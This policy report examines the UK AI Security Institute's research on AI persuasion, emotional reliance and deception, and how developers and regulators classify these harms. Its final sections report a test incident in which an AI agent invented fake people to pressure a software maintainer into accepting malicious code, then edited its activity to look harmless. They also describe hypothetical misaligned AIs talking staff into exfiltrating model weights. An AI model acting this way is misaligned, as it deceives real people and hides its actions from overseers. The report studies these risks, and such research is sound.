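The outage almost certainly caused the surge, since users did not choose when the service would fail and normal variation would not multiply posting by 30. But the extra posts may not all reflect distress. When any popular service breaks, people go online to ask whether it is down for everyone, to complain and to joke. AISI did not report a comparison with an outage at an online game or a bank, which would have shown how much of the reaction was particular to AI companions.

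AISI wrote that it had studied the activity of more than two million users, but most members of a large forum post nothing on a given day. If each of the 1,000 posts in an hour came from a different person, one member in 2,500 was posting. The others may have been upset without posting, or may not have known that anything had happened.

### What forum posts can show about withdrawal

In addiction research, withdrawal means symptoms that appear because someone has stopped using something. A post written during an outage shows how its writer felt, or claimed to feel, but not how they felt the day before. Someone who uses a chatbot to manage long-standing anxiety may be anxious without it because they have lost a way of coping. Another person may write "I'm having withdrawals" as a joke ten minutes into an outage. AISI did not publish the share of posts that described symptoms. In its report,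 it wrote of "large numbers" of such posts, but in a shorter summary it wrote only that "some" posts described withdrawal or changes in behaviour.

Posts are better at showing that an experience exists and what it is like. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined 318 posts by self-identified teenagers on the same Character.AI forum. According to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, the researchers compared the posts with known components of behavioural addiction and found signs of conflict, withdrawal and relapse. About a quarter of the posts suggested that the writer used the service for emotional or psychological support.

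Some of these teenagers asked strangers how to quit. Others drifted away from the chatbots after making new friends, or because the company's content filters annoyed them. These accounts can help researchers choose survey questions, and they suggest that loneliness may keep some teenagers on the app. They can't show how common the problem is, because teenagers who use Character.AI only occasionally have no reason to write about it.

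Comparing a forum with itself over time, and with unrelated forums, removes some of these problems. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions on which companies changed or withdrew an AI companion, and analyses the 19 with enough Reddit data. The researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the period from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa served as controls, in case the public mood had shifted for some other reason.

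Do and colleagues used software trained on earlier Reddit posts to classify whether each message expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. After a typical change, the odds of a message expressing anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. If 5% of messages had expressed anxiety before, about 5.5% would afterwards. The estimates are imprecise, as the 95% interval for anxiety runs from almost nothing to about 21%, and the interval for suicidal thoughts includes a slight fall. They found no clear average change in loneliness or depression.

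Loneliness rose more when companies gave users no help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations or keep using an older model. Suicidal language rose more when a change removed something that users needed to continue the relationship.

These shifts are much smaller than a thirtyfold surge in posts, partly because Do and colleagues measured the proportion of distressed messages, which would stay the same if ten times as many people posted in their usual tone. They also studied lasting changes rather than brief outages. Their method can't follow individuals, so the proportion could rise because calm users became upset or because upset users who rarely post came to the forum. Except where people lost a companion completely, the study included only changes that had already provoked a documented negative reaction, which probably makes companies' changes look more harmful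 than they usually are.

A direct test of withdrawal would involve asking the same users, including those who never post, the same questions before, during and after an interruption. Kirk's trial came closer, because researchers asked every participant about sadness when the week's conversations ended, but participants used chatbots that the researchers had assigned.

### Counting the tools that let AI act

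Organisations can also come to depend on AI, but they rarely discuss it on Reddit, so the team looks for signs of where this might be happening in the tools that developers publish for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. With the right tool, an agent can buy shares rather than just suggest which ones to buy, as a chatbot can.

Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* compares it to a universal plug. An MCP server is a small program that connects an agent to something outside the model, such as a calendar, a web browser or a cryptocurrency wallet. One server usually contains several tools.

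For the finance study in the Trends Report, AISI searched 27,899 public listings and identified more than 1,000 finance-related servers. A language model, with human review, placed each server on a five-level scale of autonomy. Servers on the top two levels let an agent take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read and analyse data. Their share of new releases grew between December 2024 and July 2025, most sharply in the final month.

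AISI took this as evidence that autonomous AI systems "are being deployed within critical sectors such as finance". The study supports the weaker claim that developers were publishing more tools for such systems. AISI noted that it had not checked whether the tools could do what their publishers said. The study would also count a student's cryptocurrency trading project and a bank's payment service as one server each.

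In March 2026 the institute published a much larger analysis, *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which added data on downloads. It began with 73,338 possible servers and, after duplicates and unrelated code were removed, covered 19,388 servers containing 177,436 tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

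| Measure | Earlier figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Share of downloads for tools that take action | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help in writing them | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most tools that take action support medium-stakes occupations, based on American workers' ratings of how much their own decisions affect others. Finance was an exception, with more tools in high-stakes occupations than expected. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

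### What the listings reveal about dependence

Public listings can show early what agents will soon be able to do. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built a calendar tool into Claude and eight months before OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT. The payment figures could also help a financial regulator decide which firms to question. The institute developed the monitoring with the Bank of England. Stein recommends using the monitoring for early exploration, followed by surveys, interviews and data on actual use.

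Dependence is much harder to see. Suppose two building firms download the same payment tool. One tries it for an afternoon and forgets about it, while the other dismisses its bookkeeper and lets an agent pay every supplier. Each counts as one download, but only the second firm would have trouble paying its suppliers if the agent failed. To tell them apart, we would need to know how often each firm uses the tool, whether anyone checks the payments and who could take over from the agent.

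The download figures are also incomplete, because Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records. They include repeat installations when a developer sets up a new virtual machine, but omit most tools that run on remote servers and the ready-made connections inside consumer chatbots. Stein also assumed that each installation meant using every tool on the server once. If a server has one tool for reading a calendar and nine for changing it, someone who only reads their calendar is counted as reading it once and changing it nine times. The rise from 27% to 65% is therefore good evidence that developers are downloading servers that can act, but weaker evidence of how often agents act.

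The figures are even less informative about Britain. About half of the downloads of servers with action tools came from the United States, but Stein had download locations for only 528 such servers. These locations were based on the downloaders' internet addresses, so a London firm whose software runs in an American data centre would probably count as American.

This kind of monitoring may also become less useful as agents improve. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent with a browser can pay a bill through a bank's website without any payment tool, and the listing would not show it. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents write their own tools as they need them. The study also leaves out private tools inside companies, where a bank or power company would be most likely to keep the systems it depends on.

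### Paying others to do the research

The institute also funds outside researchers, who have expertise and contacts that a small government team lacks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the government promised up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from AI risks (Computer Weekly, *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*). The institute said in its *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) that it wanted academics, companies and civil society to help prepare the systems that AI adoption would affect. UK organisations could apply with international partners.

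AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* named the first 20 projects in April 2025, each with a seed grant of up to £200,000. The first round therefore cost at most £4 million, less than half the sum the government had announced. The projects concern infrastructure and social systems that are adopting AI, including financial markets, healthcare and transport. The recipients included Adel Bibi, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, and Nick Hawes, who directs the university's robotics institute, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

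A second programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, opened in March 2025 to researchers around the world and offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to Contracts Finder (2025). The fund also covers the institute's wider security research, but the Societal Resilience team used it to invite work on its four priorities. For comparison, the institute's separate programme on AI alignment had £27 million from all its backers by February 2026.

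Outside research can also check the institute's figures. The institute and a public research council jointly funded the Oxford survey, but the institute had no role in its design, analysis or the decision to publish. Researchers cannot easily use grants to get access to companies' records of how customers use their products. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience. Microsoft can see how people use its AI products in ways that outside survey teams cannot.

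## How AI developers, regulators and other governments classify the same harms

When a developer learns that its chatbot changes users' opinions or makes them attached to it, its response depends largely on how it classifies the harm. It can treat the harm as a severe risk and set a threshold, meaning a level of capability at which it must add safeguards before release. It can also treat the harm as a product safety issue and manage it through training, terms of use and monitoring after launch. Governments can also treat it as a consumer or online-safety issue and put legal duties on the company that runs the service.

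| Classification | Usual requirement before release | Can a bad result stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk with a threshold | Test the model and, if it crosses the threshold, add safeguards and have the company's reviewers approve them | Yes, under the developer's own policy |
| Product safety | Whatever checks the developer chooses | Only if the developer decides that it should |
| Consumer or online safety | Assess the risks of the service, where the law requires it | Rarely, because regulators mostly act after launch |

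### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks dating from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and graded each risk from "low" to "critical". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. By April 2025 its recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI could not have released a model rated one grade higher under this policy unless it found a way to reduce the risk.

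That month OpenAI took persuasion off the list. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a way for frontier AI to cause the harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
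- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of 2021, at the same scale or cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can put it right.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. Measurability is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since OpenAI had been grading its models on persuasion for more than a year. Severity is a more likely one, because the harm from a dishonestly won election or a million people's loneliness has no obvious value in deaths or dollars. Persuasion also fits the last criterion badly, because opinions shift gradually and opponents have time to answer.

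The company also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would continue to forbid the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate influence operations, and support state laws on content provenance (records of where content came from). Such records help with a forged video of a candidate, but they do much less about a chatbot that argues openly with someone who knows it is a chatbot, which was roughly the situation in the institute's persuasion experiments.

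Because of the reclassification, a high score for persuasion no longer triggers any requirement under OpenAI's framework. If a model reaches a "High" level of capability in cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. The framework still covers some of the same skills as persuasion when they contribute to another danger. OpenAI's list of risks for further research includes models that trick people as part of a long autonomous operation, and models that deceive their overseers.

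Safety experts disagreed about the new version as a whole. Fortune reported that some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were worried.

### Persuasion returns in a document written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept its existing Preparedness Framework in place. The new framework covers four systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". The last includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

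OpenAI describes no tiers of capability for manipulation and calls its approach to it "exploratory", whereas it describes three tiers for each of the other three risks. It estimates how likely and how severe those three harms would be, but is still working out how to do this for manipulation. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but without tiers it is hard to know what finding about manipulation would be unacceptable.

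OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing before it. This is sensible for organised campaigns, since investigators can look for groups of accounts that produce propaganda in bulk, and a laboratory test would not reveal who plans to do so. But usage logs are poor at revealing influence that nobody organised, such as a slight political slant in a popular assistant's answers.

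In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer suited its systems, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two events prompted the decision. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Both events involve hacking, so they give no reason to expect persuasion to return to the tracked list.

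### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework as a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold above which a model could pose a severe risk without safeguards.

In the current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it meets all of these conditions:

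- It can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" over the course of its interactions with people.
- It can do so in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified.
- The result would reasonably be additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

The institute's persuasion experiments bear mainly on the first condition, and only on half of it. Most people would call the largest shift, 26 points among opponents of a policy, substantial, but it was a shift in opinion on ordinary policies, not in behaviour. Google's framework does not list its high-stakes contexts or give a number for "substantially", so outsiders could not tell from published results whether a model had reached the threshold.

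Google assesses new frontier models against its thresholds before their first external release. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google's staff must develop and test safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must then approve the release. It may consider whether another company already offers a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, because Google's release would then add less risk.

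The framework also recommends a level of security against model theft, which is the same for manipulation as for cyberattacks and weapons. Google says it did not go higher because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and because society can defend itself against large-scale manipulation. OpenAI used similar arguments to leave persuasion out altogether, while Google kept the threshold and used them to decide how much protection the risk deserves.

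Google still describes the threshold as exploratory and says it may change substantially. In April 2026 it introduced a lower tier of thresholds for harms that are significant but not severe, and applied it to weapons and misaligned models but not to manipulation. A model whose manipulation could cause significant but not severe harm therefore meets no threshold, although Google may add more categories.

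Google's manipulation category is also narrower than the institute's idea of human influence. Google places manipulation under misuse, where a "threat actor" uses the model to hurt others. If a companion chatbot works as its maker intended and makes a lonely user dependent on it, there is no threat actor, so the threshold does not cover that harm.

When Google announced the threshold, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) later described the method. Researchers measure participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a model that the researchers have explicitly steered, a model that they have not, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act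 on them. They assess both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model attempts it). This design is close to the institute's own, but usefully adds a measure of behaviour.

### Anthropic's two documents

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic reserves the policy for catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It says its "Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns", which makes persuasion and emotional reliance product matters.

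Manipulation has a minor place in the policy. A developer arguing that a misaligned model will not commit sabotage may need evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or manipulate its users. Manipulation matters there mainly as a sign of what else the model might do, rather than as a harm to the user.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says assesses harmful manipulation along with cyber offence, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. According to its announcement, Anthropic published the framework because SB 53, a Californian law, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks.

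| Developer | Own policy on severe risks | Document for regulators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Persuasion removed in April 2025 | Harmful manipulation listed, without tiers |
| Anthropic | No threshold for persuasion | Harmful manipulation assessed |
| Google | Exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | – |

OpenAI and Anthropic both include persuasion in the policies they wrote to comply with the law, but not in the ones they designed for themselves. The European code is the more likely reason, because its list of risks closely matches those in the compliance policies. The Californian law is probably not the reason, since its definition of catastrophe centres on mass casualties and very large financial losses.

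### Harmful manipulation in the European code

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security says developers must always assess four risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

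The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It is broader than Google's threshold in that a developer must consider the risk for every model the chapter covers, whether or not it has found a dangerous level of capability.

The developer analyses how likely and how serious each risk is and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the process until it is. CSET notes that developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Emotional reliance could count as one of these if it harmed enough people, but no developer has to examine it specifically. The developer also sets its own standard of acceptability, so OpenAI can list manipulation without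 saying how much would be unacceptable.

The AI Act treats some manipulation more strictly, banning AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban applies to small companies' apps as well as frontier models. It would be difficult to use against a chatbot that became persuasive or endearing through ordinary training, because someone would have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and that the technique caused significant harm.

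### The international report and the American institute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for governments, classifies influence and manipulation as malicious use, together with cyberattacks and weapons. It discusses AI companions under systemic risks, in a section on human autonomy, and notes that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. This split is similar to the institute's division between persuasion and relationship-seeking. It matters in practice because classifying a harm as malicious use suggests looking for a culprit, while a systemic risk can arise even when every company and user behaves normally.

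The report has no legal force and sets no requirements that developers must meet before releasing a model. It can influence what governments test, but the US government has taken a narrower approach.

The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, four months after Britain renamed its own. The Commerce Department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of rival countries. In an evaluation that September, the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as American models did.

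That test covers what a model writes, and the centre did not measure whether readers believed it. The classification also depends on the developer's nationality, so it would not include an American chatbot that changed Americans' opinions just as effectively. The British institute takes nearly the opposite approach to persuasion, studying the effect on people whatever country the model comes from.

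American states have dealt with companion chatbots separately from catastrophic risks. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It also bars them from running a companion chatbot without a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, regardless of how capable the model is. A different California law covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, though the same model may be behind both kinds of product.

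### What British regulators already cover

Several British regulators have powers over parts of the subject. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which Parliament wrote mainly with social media and search engines in mind. In November 2024, Ofcom explained that the Act also covers some chatbots, including those that users create and share with others on a platform and those that search across websites. A chatbot that only held private conversations could fall outside the Act, so the law's reach depended more on a product's features than on its effects.

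In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by making all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content. The rules require companies to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal material on their service, and to reassess it before significantly changing the service's design, which could include replacing the model behind a chatbot. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

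The UK's Online Safety Act covers only some of the harms that the AI Security Institute studies. Foreign interference is one of the offences it covers, so a hostile state's propaganda campaign could fall under it. But a chatbot produces nothing illegal when it persuades an adult to support a lawful policy or tells a user that it missed her. The Act gives children more protection, including from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. However, it was designed around individual pieces of content, and emotional attachment can develop over hundreds of messages, none of which would break a rule.

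The Electoral Commission oversees how parties and campaigners raise and spend money, and enforces the rule that digital campaign material must carry an imprint, a statement of who is responsible for it. If a party paid for a chatbot to canvass voters, the cost could count towards its spending limit and the chatbot might need an imprint. The commission does not judge whether campaign claims are true, so a chatbot's false claims would generally be outside its remit. A general-purpose assistant that leaned towards one party would generally be outside it too, if no campaigner had paid for it.

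Consumer law covers some of these harms, and the Competition and Markets Authority can act against companies that mislead customers or put unfair pressure on them. A companion app that used a false warning to sell subscriptions would be a fairly clear case, because the company would have deceived customers into paying. The authority would have a much weaker case if a user had simply grown fond of the app and paid for it willingly.

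All these bodies start from a service, a campaign or a sale when they classify harms. The institute can test how persuasive a new model is before its release, which none of them routinely does.

### The institute's agreements with companies

In December 2025 the institute extended its partnership with Google DeepMind from testing models to joint research. The partners planned to study "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows its instructions correctly but behaves in ways that are bad for people's well-being. An example is the case of the lonely man with the companion chatbot, which Google's manipulation threshold does not cover. The partners also planned to study how AI might affect the economy and the labour market.

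The value of the Microsoft partnership for research on societal resilience will depend on what data the company shares. Neither research partnership requires the company involved to hold back a model because of what the researchers find.

Companies have changed products after the institute reported problems, but the best-documented cases concern misuse. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the institute had tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for ways around their safeguards against biological misuse. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies and further training the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

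It is hard to find a public example of a developer making a chatbot less persuasive or less companionable because of the institute's findings. This may be partly because companies often adjust a model's tone without explaining why. The incentives also differ. If a developer blocks a way that a tester found to get weapons advice from a chatbot, almost no ordinary customer loses anything, but making the chatbot less warm could remove something customers like, as Kirk's trial suggests.

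## Whether persuasion and emotional reliance are frontier security risks

By the institute's own criteria, deception has the strongest case for being treated as a security risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons. The case for including political persuasion depends heavily on who controls the chatbot. Emotional reliance deserves public research, but the word "security" doesn't describe it well. Some critics think the institute should leave most of these harms to other organisations, while others think it studies too few of them.

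### The tests in the research agenda

The AI Security Institute lists three main "factors" for choosing which risks to study: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI would make it particularly worse, and whether a government-backed research body is the best place to work on solutions. Since the institute calls these factors, a risk does not have to meet all three.

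The institute words the first test in two ways in its agenda. It joins severe harm and national security with "or" when explaining its priorities, but with "and" when introducing its six risk domains. The difference matters most for emotional reliance. A companion app that made 100,000 people ill would pass the "or" version, but would fail the "and" version unless it also threatened national security. The institute lists human influence and societal resilience directly under the "and" sentence, so either it believes both involve threats to national security or it did not mean the "and" literally. The "or" version fits its research better.

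Ministers have used "security" broadly. In his letter of February 2025, Kyle counted fraud and child sexual abuse among "serious AI risks with security implications", so his use of the term covers crimes against individuals as well as attacks on the state. He also spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values and way of life", as The Independent reported. That description would cover a foreign attempt to steer British voters but not someone's growing attachment to a chatbot.

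The institute has no power to make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so the test of government involvement can't rest on legal force. But the institute has money for very large trials, no product to sell, and working relationships with the police and intelligence agencies that few universities could match.

### The case for inclusion

In her talk, Gausen described human influence as an under-researched part of AI safety. She called it "urgent" because there are already reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy beliefs linked to AI, and "foundational" because influencing a person can be a step towards other disasters.

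The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had made a similar point about urgency when it founded the institute. But Gausen admitted that researchers' understanding of the causes is "still quite immature". *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, a literature review on the forum LessWrong, mentions a 14-year-old who died by suicide after ten months of intensive use of Character.AI. The order of events does not show how much the chatbot contributed, but a month-long trial with volunteers from the general population could easily miss harm of this kind.

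The evidence on conspiracy theories is more direct. *From Discovery to Deployment*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a study of nearly 3,000 people in which GPT-4o increased belief in conspiracy theories as effectively as it reduced it. Participants' trust in AI rose more after they talked to the version that promoted the theories than to the version that argued against them. Telling the model to use only accurate information shifted the balance towards the truth. That is an easy remedy for a well-meaning company, but someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would leave the instruction out.

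People who favour inclusion also point to the number of users. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, a lead author of the institute's persuasion study says 900 million people talk to an AI chatbot every week. If a chatbot seriously harmed one in 10,000 of them, 90,000 people would suffer. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* applies similar reasoning to crime, where even a low rate of successful persuasion could do serious damage. It therefore proposes measuring whether models try to persuade people of harmful things, rather than whether they succeed. Measuring attempts needs no human participants.

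Small effects can matter when they are multiplied across a large population. This argument is strongest for rare, severe harm to individuals, because a user whom a chatbot makes ill is not helped when it improves another user's mood. Opposite shifts among voters can cancel out, so the argument applies to politics mainly when one company or government biases the same assistant in the same direction for everybody.

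Gausen's other reason, that influence is foundational, applies to AI systems that need a person's help to do something dangerous. Her examples are loss of control and weight exfiltration, which means copying a model's underlying files out of the company that holds them. A model without permission to copy those files might convince an engineer that the copy was a routine backup.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a similar scenario inside a government. An AI system secretly loyal to a foreign state might tell an official that a longtime adviser was undermining her, and supply evidence. She would only have to believe something plausible. The institute's persuasion trials are a poor guide to this danger because they measured average changes of opinion among the public. Such an attacker has to convince only one person, although that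 person usually has colleagues who can check the story.

### How the three harms compare

The first test is about potential harm, so a risk can meet it without proven damage. But almost any technology could lead to disaster through a long enough chain of hypothetical events. Applying the test fairly would mean requiring a plausible route to severe harm and some evidence that the steps along it can happen.

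| Harm | Severe, widespread or a threat to national security? | Worse with the most advanced AI? | Best done by a government-backed body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political persuasion | Yes, if a state or a major AI company steers a popular assistant; otherwise doubtful | Partly | Partly; universities can run the trials but rarely have unreleased models |
| Deception | Yes, as a step in fraud, cyberattacks or loss of control | Yes, especially for agents | Yes |
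| Emotional reliance | Severe for some people; nobody knows how many | Little evidence | Yes for research, but regulators would have to apply most remedies |

### Political persuasion

A political party that uses a persuasive chatbot poses little threat to national security. The shifts in opinion that researchers have measured are real but mostly fade within months, other parties can use the same tools, and voters have to agree to talk to the chatbot.

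The danger is greater when someone already has an audience. If a hostile state secretly altered an assistant that ten million people in Britain used, it would not have to win their attention, and they might never hear the other side. Nobody has documented such an operation on this scale. But the trials show that models can change opinions, and assistants already have large audiences, so the route is plausible enough to pass the first test.

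*Risks from AI persuasion* describes a much worse outcome, in which highly effective persuasion transmits ideologies so faithfully that it leads to stable authoritarianism. The experiments found no persuasion nearly that strong. The scenario is a reason to keep measuring persuasion, since the institute's founders wanted it to "minimise surprise", but the scenario is too speculative to justify a large share of the budget.

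The need for a government body is also less clear than for weapons research. AISI ran its main persuasion study with colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and university researchers have run large trials about real candidates without AISI. The institute's particular advantage is early access to models, but its published persuasion trials made little use of this because they mostly tested models already on the market.

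The institute should therefore monitor political persuasion, but the evidence does not support treating every persuasive model as a security threat.

### Small open models and the link to the frontier

If anyone can train a small model to persuade as well as a large one, the danger of persuasion is not limited to frontier AI. Gausen said her team had used post-training to raise small, open models "to the level of the frontier". This slightly overstates the result, because the best small model only matched an older version of GPT-4o. Even so, AISI concluded in the Trends Report that such training lets a wider range of people use these capabilities.

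A propagandist who runs an open model on his own computers doesn't have to get past a company's safeguards. AISI notes that people can remove open models' safeguards quickly and cheaply, and that developers can't repair weaknesses in copies they no longer control. The propagandist could keep using his copy even if every frontier company made its chatbots less persuasive.

The institute faces the same problem in its other domains. Any given level of capability becomes cheaper over time, and by late 2025 the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models give defenders an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. On this view, testing frontier models is worthwhile because it shows what cheap models will soon be able to do.

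The buffer is probably less useful against persuasion than against hacking. A software company can use six months to find and fix flaws in its software, and the fixes last. The best-supported defence in *reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* is "inoculation", teaching people to recognise a manipulative technique before they meet it. Inoculation works, but in one analysis its effect started to fade after about two weeks, so a government could not expect voters inoculated in spring to be well protected in autumn.

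It is also uncertain how much more persuasive AI systems would become through greater intelligence alone. *levels of superpersuasion* sets out the case that people often persuade others by offering things they want, such as money, status or exciting company, which an AI system cannot supply just by being clever. This argument makes sense for favours and purchases but is less convincing for political opinions, where chatbots have persuaded people by supplying information. An agent with access to a bank account could also offer money.

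A better reason to test frontier models for persuasion is that so many people already use them, but this calls for a different kind of test. In the institute's main experiments, researchers told the models to persuade people. Users of a popular assistant mostly ask it for information or help with documents, so it would be more useful to test whether its ordinary answers favour one side and whether users' views shift in that direction.

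Political persuasion therefore only partly passes the second test. The most capable models are more persuasive than older or smaller ones, but the difference is too small to confine the danger to the most capable models.

### Deception

Deception passes all three tests, mainly because it enables other harms. Fraud, which is on Kyle's list of security risks, depends on it. Many cyberattacks begin with social engineering, in which someone tricks an employee.

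Until 2026, much of the argument that AI could use deception as a step in a cyberattack relied on imagined examples. That July, the AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cyber challenge and access to the internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real software project, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. It invented several people online and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reported. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

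Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. But the institute had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and mistakes in some of the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve by permitted means. This only partly explains the behaviour, because an agent also acted this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge legitimately. The institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, nearly all of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It could not say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that the people were real.

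The incident is the best evidence that more advanced AI makes deception more dangerous. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier generations of models, and it wrote that it had not revisited that decision quickly enough as capabilities grew. It had never before seen an agent aim social engineering at real people. The agent had to research its target, keep up several identities and adapt when its plan met resistance, which is far more than a chatbot that can only answer messages could do.

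Posing as several people may be a particularly effective form of deception. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* identifies conformity as one of the most reliable findings in research on influence. In the classic experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it, but only 5% to 10% of the time when one other person dissented. An agent with several fake accounts can try to surround someone with apparent agreement, which a single chatbot cannot do. The maintainer's refusal shows that people can resist this tactic.

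The institute may still need a separate programme on human influence, even though its security staff discovered the incident during a cyber test. A cyber test mainly shows whether an agent attempts deception. To find out how often people fall for it, researchers need participants who have agreed to take part, as they did in the institute's deduction game.

A government body also has advantages here. Developers allow the institute to switch off safety filters that other customers cannot, and it can pass what it learns to the agencies that deal with cyberattacks. But it also has to test carefully. In July it had no monitoring designed to stop the agents while they were running, and its general security checks raised the alarm only after data had started to leave its systems.

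### Emotional reliance

Emotional reliance may severely harm some people, and the harm could be widespread, since a third of adults in the institute's survey reported some emotional use of AI. However, the month-long trial found no damage to well-being on average, and nobody knows how many people are seriously harmed outside such trials. If severe and widespread harm is enough by itself, the subject narrowly passes the first test.

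A threat to national security would be much harder to show. The institute's concern is that one-sided bonds leave users open to manipulation. A foreign intelligence service might, for example, run a companion app and collect what lonely soldiers told it about their work. Better advice to soldiers and scrutiny of who owns the app would address that without limiting how affectionate chatbots in general can be.

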